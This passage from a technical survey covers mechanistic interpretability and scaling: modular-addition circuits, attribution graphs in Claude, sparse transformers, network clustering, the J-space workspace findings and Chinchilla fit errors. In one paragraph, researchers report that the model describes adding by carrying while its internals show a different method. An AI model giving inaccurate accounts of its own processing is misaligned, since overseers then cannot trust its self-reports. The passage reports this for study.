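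There are 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping A gives the right output for 10 of them if we match A to the neuron h₁, and for all 16 if we match it to the direction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the share of pairs with the right output, the interchange intervention accuracy, to measure how closely an algorithm fits a network. It also covers swaps along directions, which it calls distributed interchange interventions. In a large network nobody can guess the right direction, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes how to search for it.

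More than one algorithm can pass every test. "Count the inputs, then subtract two if both are on" also passes, with h₁ as the count. Nobody can try every pair of inputs on a language model, so a perfect score there covers only the sampled pairs.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the best-known complete example in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. The network has one attention layer with four heads and one feed-forward layer with 512 neurons, with roughly 226,000 weights in all. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to get nearly all the others right.

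On a clock with 113 hours, adding means turning the hand further. The network uses several such clocks, which run at different speeds. On the clock with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so counting from 0 to 112 and then to 0 again takes the hand round k times. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of this angle, each of which traces a wave as a increases.

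Write w for 2πk/113. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the waves for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network now has the angle of the sum, and has to compare it with each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

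For any particular c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the output weights can store them. The score for c adds up the results from five clocks:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The coefficients αₖ set how much each clock counts. Here are the terms for 50 + 80 and four possible answers, with every αₖ set to 1 for simplicity:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
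|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |

For c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so every hand has made a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. A single clock would be enough in principle, but with k = 14 alone, 17 would score only 0.002 higher than 25. The clock with k = 35 puts 25 almost exactly opposite the right answer. With all five clocks, the highest score for any wrong answer is 2.59, for both 1 and 33.

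### Does the network really use this formula?

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the waves in the weights. The embedding substantially uses only six of the 56 distinct frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those six. The matrix that turns the 512 neurons into 113 scores is almost exactly a rank-10 product of the kind described earlier, with one cosine and one sine for each frequency. This product leaves out less than 0.55% of the matrix's overall size. The activations along the ten directions closely follow the cosine and sine of w(a + b), as the trigonometry requires. With fitted coefficients, the formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each answer to each pair.

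These patterns could still be a by-product of some other mechanism, so the researchers tested this by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas, and the loss rose by only 3%.

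The formula does the task better than the network does. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. The 5% of variance that the formula misses therefore doesn't help the network get answers right. So the formula explains the network's success very well but leaves out a small part of what the network computes.

The network also showed grokking, the sudden late improvement on new cases, and knowing the formula let the researchers see what led up to it. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. The wave mechanism then formed gradually until about pass 9,400. Performance on new pairs improved only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The outputs alone would not have shown most of this, because the mechanism was in place well before the network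 could use it reliably.

Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same formula, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. The formula is therefore closer to a law when the frequencies are left unspecified, since the list 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 describes only one network. Nanda and colleagues also found broadly similar results with other prime numbers and other network depths. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how the waves develop from random weights in a simpler, two-layer network. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead to a different mechanism for the same task.

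### Tracing one answer through a large model

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case because the network has only one task, researchers can run every possible input, and the mathematics was already familiar. Even so, Nanda and colleagues had to do a great deal of work by hand. A language model has far more components and uses them for far more tasks, so researchers need help even to find the relevant parts.

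Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, automated much of this search at Anthropic. They begin by building a replacement model, in which learned features do the work of the feed-forward layers. A sparse autoencoder only rewrites a layer's activations, but their cross-layer transcoder learns to produce what the feed-forward layers would have produced. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one:

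ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation of feed-forward layer ℓ, a(j) lists the features at layer j, and D(j→ℓ) holds the directions in which those features write to layer ℓ. Training penalises errors and active features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at each token.

The replacement imitates the original only roughly. On a smaller test model with 18 layers, its most likely next token matched the original's for only half the prompts (the researchers had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident). To study a single prompt, they therefore add a correction wherever the features' output differs from the original's, and hold the attention patterns, which determine the tokens each head copies from, at their values in the original run. The outputs then match exactly, but only because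 of the corrections. These play the same role as the list of dots in Dennett's "five bars, except for the following dots", but nobody can interpret them.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the corrections and the possible outputs. The connection from s to t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) measures how strongly s feeds into t without going through another feature. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next feature's input. With attention fixed, these contributions add up exactly to the total input of t, so the graph accounts for every feature's activity in full.

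Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections. A pruning step adds up the strengths of all the paths from each node to the output, then drops nodes and connections with little influence. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. For one prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, one of 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one of 27 nodes scored 0.58. People then group similar features by hand, so their judgement partly shapes the simple diagrams that readers see.

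### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows that the model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9", which activates features for sums ending in 5. Features for numbers near 36 and near 59 lead to "the sum is near 92". The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 nearest to 92.

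The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in an addition table. Such a step is useful because a feature that takes two numbers directly as input cannot detect a particular sum, such as 5. It adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total is high enough. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for both sums that make 5, it must also be active for at least one of the others. A single neuron cannot detect "exactly one input is on" for the same reason.

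To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of chosen features in the model itself. Reversing those for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The two paths are evidently separate, but the account isn't precise enough to predict every wrong answer. It also has no formula like Nanda and colleagues', which gives an exact score for every answer.

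When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

The "6 plus 9" feature was also active when the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements too, and in other texts that never mention addition. This is good evidence that it adds digits wherever the model has to add. The computation can be described in other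 ways, though. Ameisen and colleagues mention work by Kantamneni and Tegmark that describes addition in language models with clocks like those in the small transformer.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is a rough judgement by the method's developers, but it helps readers avoid treating the clear examples as typical.

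The graph's largest omission is how the model selects which tokens to attend to. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the token that followed "Aunt" last time. The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", not how the head found it. Similarly, when the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows information flowing from the correct option but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

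The corrections can also hide the mechanism. When the model refused a garbled request to write malware, corrections made up almost all the nodes on the garbled words, so nobody could trace why it refused. The replacement may also reach the right output through different steps from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers.

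*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to one that generates images. In one test, *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 feed-forward layers at once with imitations, with no corrections. The pictures kept their overall composition and style but lost fine detail. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training the transcoders and building the graphs.

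Attention is harder to add. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still hold the attention patterns fixed, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) lists this among the method's limitations. Kamath and colleagues have made some progress. Their work, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), explains attention patterns through pairs of features, one on the attending token and one on the token it attends to. But the explanations are usually not simple, because several heads contribute.

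### Training a model to have smaller circuits

In the OpenAI experiment described earlier, Gao and colleagues instead made the model itself simpler, so that they could trace a circuit through its actual weights, including those for attention. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

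They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. To find the circuit for a task, they learned an on-off switch for each node, which is a neuron or a single channel for reading, writing or attention. Nodes that were switched off were held at their average value. They looked for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

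The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the model, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies a value from the tokens that match best. The first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark. This account explains both what the head copies and why it attends to the opening mark, whereas an attribution graph would not explain both.

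A second circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a list inside a list. But two open brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in ten, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The full model made this mistake when the researchers tested it. They also caused errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. Predicting new mistakes is stronger evidence than matching the behaviour used to find the circuit, because the researchers had not fitted the explanation to those cases.

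Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to explain each of three circuits, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. Circuits for harder tasks still contained nodes that served several functions. The researchers also acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the full model does.

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has simpler circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so the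 most capable models probably won't be built this way.

### What sparse models can tell us about ordinary ones

Researchers might still learn from a sparse model what to look for in a dense one. The long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability. That is some evidence that they average brackets too, although a different mechanism could have the same weakness.

Gao and colleagues looked for a more direct link by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change for a second task, predicting a colon at the end of a line, had a weaker effect.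 In both cases, the channel changed in the sparse model corresponded to something the dense model uses. This doesn't establish that the dense model has the same circuit. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they tried only two tasks on a four-layer dense model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have a meaning that someone could state and check. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models did, far more than in dense models. So even if a dense model closes its strings by the same algorithm, someone looking for the nine connections in its weights would probably not find them.

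## Do trained networks have parts larger than a single feature?

The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark is part of a network, but it is used for only one task. The arithmetic unit of the 6502 processor is used in every game the chip runs, and anyone describing the chip would begin with units of that size. A trained network with similar units would be much easier to describe, just as Simon's building was easier to describe room by room. But nobody designed the units of a trained network, so researchers have to look for them.

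### From a network to a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them. The simplest way to turn a network into a graph is to make each neuron a node and each weight a link, with the weight's absolute value as the link's strength. This ignores the weight's sign because a neuron that strongly suppresses another is as closely tied to it as one that strongly activates it. In the nine-weight network, the weight between h₂ and the output is −2, so the link has a strength of 2.

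Researchers can also run the network on many inputs and link neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Over the four possible inputs, the activations of h₁ and h₂ have a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect agreement), yet no weight connects them. A graph made from activations may therefore contain different groups from one made from weights, because it links neurons that respond to the same inputs rather than neurons that affect each other directly.

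The choice of nodes matters too. The individual numbers in a transformer's residual stream depend on a largely arbitrary choice of axes, as explained earlier, so if a graph uses those numbers as nodes, its groups might also depend on that choice. This is less likely if the nodes are neurons.

### Scoring the groups

In a good division, most links stay inside their group. The usual score for this is modularity:

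Q = Σ [e_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups. The number of links in the graph is m, the number of links inside group c is e_c, and d_c is the sum of its members' degrees, where a node's degree is its number of links. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is roughly the share we would expect if we cut every link in half and rejoined the halves at random, because each half belongs to group c with probability d_c/2m.

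Take two triangles joined by one link, which makes seven links in all. Each triangle has three links inside it, and its corners have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. So

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36

If we put all six nodes in one group, Q is 0. If we instead move one end of the joining link into the other triangle's group, Q is about 0.12. Both values are lower than the Q of the division that most people would choose.

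A high score doesn't show that the graph has real groups, however. In a ring of 100 nodes, each linked to its two neighbours, no place is a better border than any other. But if we cut the ring into ten arcs of ten nodes, each arc has nine links inside it and degrees that add up to 20, so

Q = 10 × [9/100 − (20/200)²] = 0.8

The ring's score of 0.8 is more than twice that of the triangles. A large graph can be divided in so many ways that the best division usually scores well. Researchers therefore run the same search on shuffled versions of the graph for comparison. If we rejoin the ring's links at random, keeping two per node, we get one or more new rings that score about as high, so the 0.8 is not evidence of groups.

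### Clusters in image classifiers

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made this comparison for networks that classify images. They built each graph from the weights and used spectral clustering, which gives every neuron a few coordinates so that strongly linked neurons end up close together, then groups neurons by position. They scored the groups with the normalised cut instead of Q. This score divides the total strength of the links leaving each group by d_c, which now adds up link strengths instead of counting links, and sums the results. Lower scores are better, and the two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29.

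Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups, so the worst possible score was 12. Assigning neurons to equal groups at random would give a score of about 11. Untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so the method finds weak groups even in random weights.

Training made most of these networks more clustered. To test whether this was only because some weights had become much larger than others, the researchers compared each trained network with 50 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were often more clustered than all 50 copies. Penalties on the size of the weights improved the raw clustering score before pruning, but made the networks less clustered relative to their shuffled copies. Much of that improvement therefore seems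 to come from the mix of large and small weights rather than their arrangement.

The clearest positive result came from six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Filan and colleagues found them reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Mid-sized networks trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set usually failed this comparison unless the training combined dropout with pruning, which removes most of the weights. Without pruning, they were no more clustered than untrained networks. An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reported that five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less clustered than all 320 of their shuffled copies. It described trained networks, including those more clustered than their shuffled copies, as "still rather monolithic in an absolute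 sense".

Filan and colleagues also tested whether a network's task affects how clustered it is. They put two pictures side by side and trained networks either to name the class that both pictures shared or to add the two class numbers. Adding requires the network to work out each half separately, much like the tasks that produced modules in Kashtan and Alon's evolved circuits. The networks that added were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies, but their raw clustering scores were no better. A task with separate parts therefore seems to have some effect on the arrangement of the weights, but it doesn't split the network in two.

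A cluster of weights may still have no particular function. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) tested groups of neurons for importance, by switching off the whole group, and for coherence, by generating images that activate the whole group. He compared each group with randomly chosen neurons from the same layer. Some of the groups found by clustering were important and coherent, but not all. In the networks trained on CIFAR-10, groups based on activations were more coherent than random groups unusually often. This is some reason to prefer activations for finding neurons with a common function, although neurons that respond to the same inputs should look coherent anyway.

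Designers can also build borders in. One of the ImageNet networks, Inception-V3, had a good raw score, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a feed-forward layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The architecture guarantees that the blocks are separate, but not that each has its own subject, as the name "expert" might imply. An expert that received an eighth of all tokens but half of all punctuation marks would be specialised in punctuation. If it received an eighth of every kind of token, its separation from the other blocks would tell us little about what it does.

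### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* a different kind of large part, found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other Anthropic models. This part, which they call the J-space, is a set of directions in the residual stream rather than a group of neurons. The directions correspond to words the model could output, and many components read from and write to them.

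The J stands for Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output of a function changes with each input. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 prompts, every token t, and every token t′ from t onwards. If the stream at layer ℓ moves a little in some direction, J(ℓ) gives the average effect on the final layer, now and later in the text. The model's own last multiplication then turns this into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers call the procedure the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The average matters because, in a single prompt, a direction may lead to a word for reasons that apply nowhere else.

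The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so any activation could be written as a combination of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count an activation as in the J-space only if it is a weighted sum of a few of them, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. Most of what the model represents falls outside the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

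### Swapping one thought for another

Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. At the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the stream and changed nothing else. The model then answered 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

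A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions of this type, which also covered months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

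These swaps show that changing the J-space can change the answers, but changing other directions might work just as well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each hidden step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing in different ways. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which made up only 10 to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, the rate for the remainder fell to 6%, so most of its effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. This is the best evidence in the paper that the J-space has a special role, because the larger part could easily have mattered more.

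Other tasks barely use the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also tracks line length so that it can break the next line in the right place, but the number appears in the J-space only when a question requires it. Changing the number there altered the model's answer about the length but not where it broke the line.

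Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token also affected some tasks much more than others. When the researchers did this across enough layers, the model could answer almost no questions with a hidden step, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text or pick out an answer from a passage. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

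### Stages from input to output

The lens also divides the model into stages. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100 by depth. For each pair of layers, they compared which tokens' directions lay close together and which far apart. The layers fell into three blocks, and this pattern stayed similar within each block. Up to about layer 38, the lens gives mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, it shows concepts that persist from one token to the next, such as a planned rhyme or an intermediate sum. In the last few layers, it shows mainly the next word. The researchers call the three blocks the sensory, workspace and motor stages.

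For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the larger model Opus 4.5 goes through the steps in order. The lens gives 21 the top rank at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

Noise in the early layers could be a failure of the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested the first border without it. They blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions and put the blend into ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at a certain proportion. They also cite Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues, who used a different measure and found a core of middle layers that combine information, with more redundant layers on either side.

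Directions for related words also seem to lie close together. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". A word scores highly if the activation points along its direction, so "whale" may appear only because its direction is close to that of "shark". After the model had read a few words of an 80-word list of animals, nearly the whole list was present, including words it had not reached yet. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. A count of 25 active directions therefore greatly overstates the number of separate ideas in the J-space.

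Features that are close together interfere with each other, as the pentagon of five features showed, and related features are often active at the same time. A network might still benefit from placing related features close together, because mistaking a shark for a whale probably does less harm than mistaking it for an invoice.

### Is it a global workspace?

Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and unconsciously, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space does a similar job in the model. The model can report the J-space's contents, call them up on request and use them in reasoning, while routine processing goes on elsewhere. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they don't claim to have found the specialised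 processors that the workspace connects in the theory. Their evidence supports a common format but leaves open whether the rest of the model divides into modules.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, welcomed the result as a landmark in a commentary that Anthropic had invited, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The commentary also lists important differences. The theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, but the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the stream. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, and a transformer has no loops within a single pass. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues had also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. After the first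 draft of the commentary, Gurnee and colleagues added the experiment with blended countries, which provides some evidence of it.

Erik Hoel is far more critical in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), where he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. He objects that the researchers dropped most of the requirements for a workspace, keeping only those that naturally go with being able to report something. This is a fair objection to some of the evidence. The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so changing them would be expected to change what the model says, as Gurnee and colleagues accept. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the same directions carry the hidden step in a question about spiders, or that the model goes on writing Spanish after the swap. Those results could have come out differently,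 so they support a claim about how the model processes information. They do not refute Hoel's objection to treating the J-space as a measure of consciousness.

Neel Nanda repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he concludes that the J-lens has found something significant, whether or not it resembles a global workspace. He prefers to call it a working memory for intermediate results, and regards the lens as a rough way to read it. He also considered whether the swaps might work without any hidden step, because if the directions for France and Paris overlap, replacing "France" might replace part of the answer. Such overlap would not easily explain why Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. Nanda finds this evidence convincing overall,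 although the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the Qwen prompts.

### How sharp are the boundaries?

None of these parts has a sharp boundary. The clusters in image classifiers can be detected mainly by comparing the network with versions whose weights have been shuffled, and most of a typical network's connections run between clusters. The boundaries between a language model's stages look sharper, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that sampling only 25 layers exaggerates this sharpness, and that the change is more gradual in some models. They chose the end of the workspace stage after looking at the measurements and have no principled definition of it. Predictions of the next word sometimes appear well before that point.

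The boundary of the J-space is partly a matter of choice, since the limit of 25 directions is somewhat arbitrary. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The researchers measured how much each feed-forward layer amplifies different directions to see how strongly the model's weights respond to the J-space. The layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. But in the early part of the workspace stage, they amplified some sparse autoencoder features close to the J-space even more, which suggests that the lens doesn't capture the boundary exactly.

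A more practical test of separateness is to damage the connections. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace stage that seem most specialised in copying J-space contents from token to token. When they switched these heads off, the model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But the model's success rate at reporting a concept that the researchers had inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. So damage can impair this function while leaving most ordinary prediction intact. Nobody can yet predict whether the model will use the J-space for a new task.

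## Which regularities can be stated as mathematical laws, and how widely do they hold?

A law has an exact form and a stated scope, so it leaves less to the researcher's choice than the boundary of the J-space did. Researchers can fit a formula to measurements, as Kepler fitted ellipses to the planets' positions, or derive one from assumptions, as Newton later derived the ellipses from gravity. A fitted formula may fail outside the range of the measurements. A derived formula holds wherever its assumptions do, but it can be hard to check whether a real network satisfies them.

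### Predicting a language model's loss

The best-known scaling law is a fitted formula for a language model's loss, given its number of weights, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted the constants to more than 400 training runs. They also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per weight.

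Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They worked from a published figure, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and used 240 of the runs. Their result was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 14% would have the same loss. The original constants give a different answer, as the table shows. Its last two columns give the drop in loss from doubling the model or the data. Either doubling takes about the same amount of compute, because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D.

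| Constants | E | Model term | Data term | Loss | Doubling N | Doubling D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The predicted losses differ by only a few per cent, but the resulting advice differs much more. With the original constants, adding data helps more than adding weights, while with the new ones both help equally at Chinchilla's size. The best ratio falls from about 70 tokens per weight to about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, which agreed with their two other estimation methods.

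The original fit was wrong because the researchers averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. This mistake also made the results look far too certain. The researchers reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

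Mistakes like this are easy to make. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to replicate them, and that choices made in the fitting can change the conclusions. The definition of N also matters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues counted all of a model's weights, whereas an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues left out those that turn tokens into vectors.

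The advice to increase weights and data together is more robust than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly changes with compute if α and β are nearly equal. A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the ratio by about 16% with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, but raises it by about 80% with the original ones.

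The form of the equation is also open to revision. For a model with a single weight and unlimited data, it predicts a loss of about 484, although giving each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would give a loss of only 10.8. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists six requirements for how a scaling law should behave at the extremes and finds that Chinchilla's formula violates five. The paper's own formula cannot predict a loss higher than that of an uninformed guess, and it adds a term for overfitting, which matters when a model trains on the same data many times. It reduces to Chinchilla's formula when data is plentiful and the model trains on it once.

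*Skaling* (2026) shows that a good fit can be a poor guide to how well a formula extrapolates. On one set of training runs, Chinchilla's formula had an R² of 0.995 (1 would be a perfect fit) and the new formula had 0.998. When the researchers extrapolated to bigger models, the new formula's error was about a third of Chinchilla's, although the two did about equally well at the furthest extrapolation tested.

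We can learn almost nothing about how a network is organised from these formulas, or from any law about average error. The exponents may still offer a clue, because some theories trace them to the shape of the data, and others to superposition or to how often a task requires each skill. But Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings before anyone has measured them.

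### The edge of stability

Training also follows a law that is partly derived. Think of the loss as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. Its sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction, or more exactly the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose there is one weight w and the loss is ½sw², so that the sharpness is s. The gradient is sw, and with a learning rate η each training step gives

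w(t+1) = (1 − ηs) w(t)

If the learning rate is 0.01 and the sharpness is 150, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w jumps from side to side but approaches the minimum. At a sharpness of 200 the factor is −1, and w jumps back and forth forever. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps w is about 117 times as far from the minimum as it started. The limit on sharpness is therefore 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

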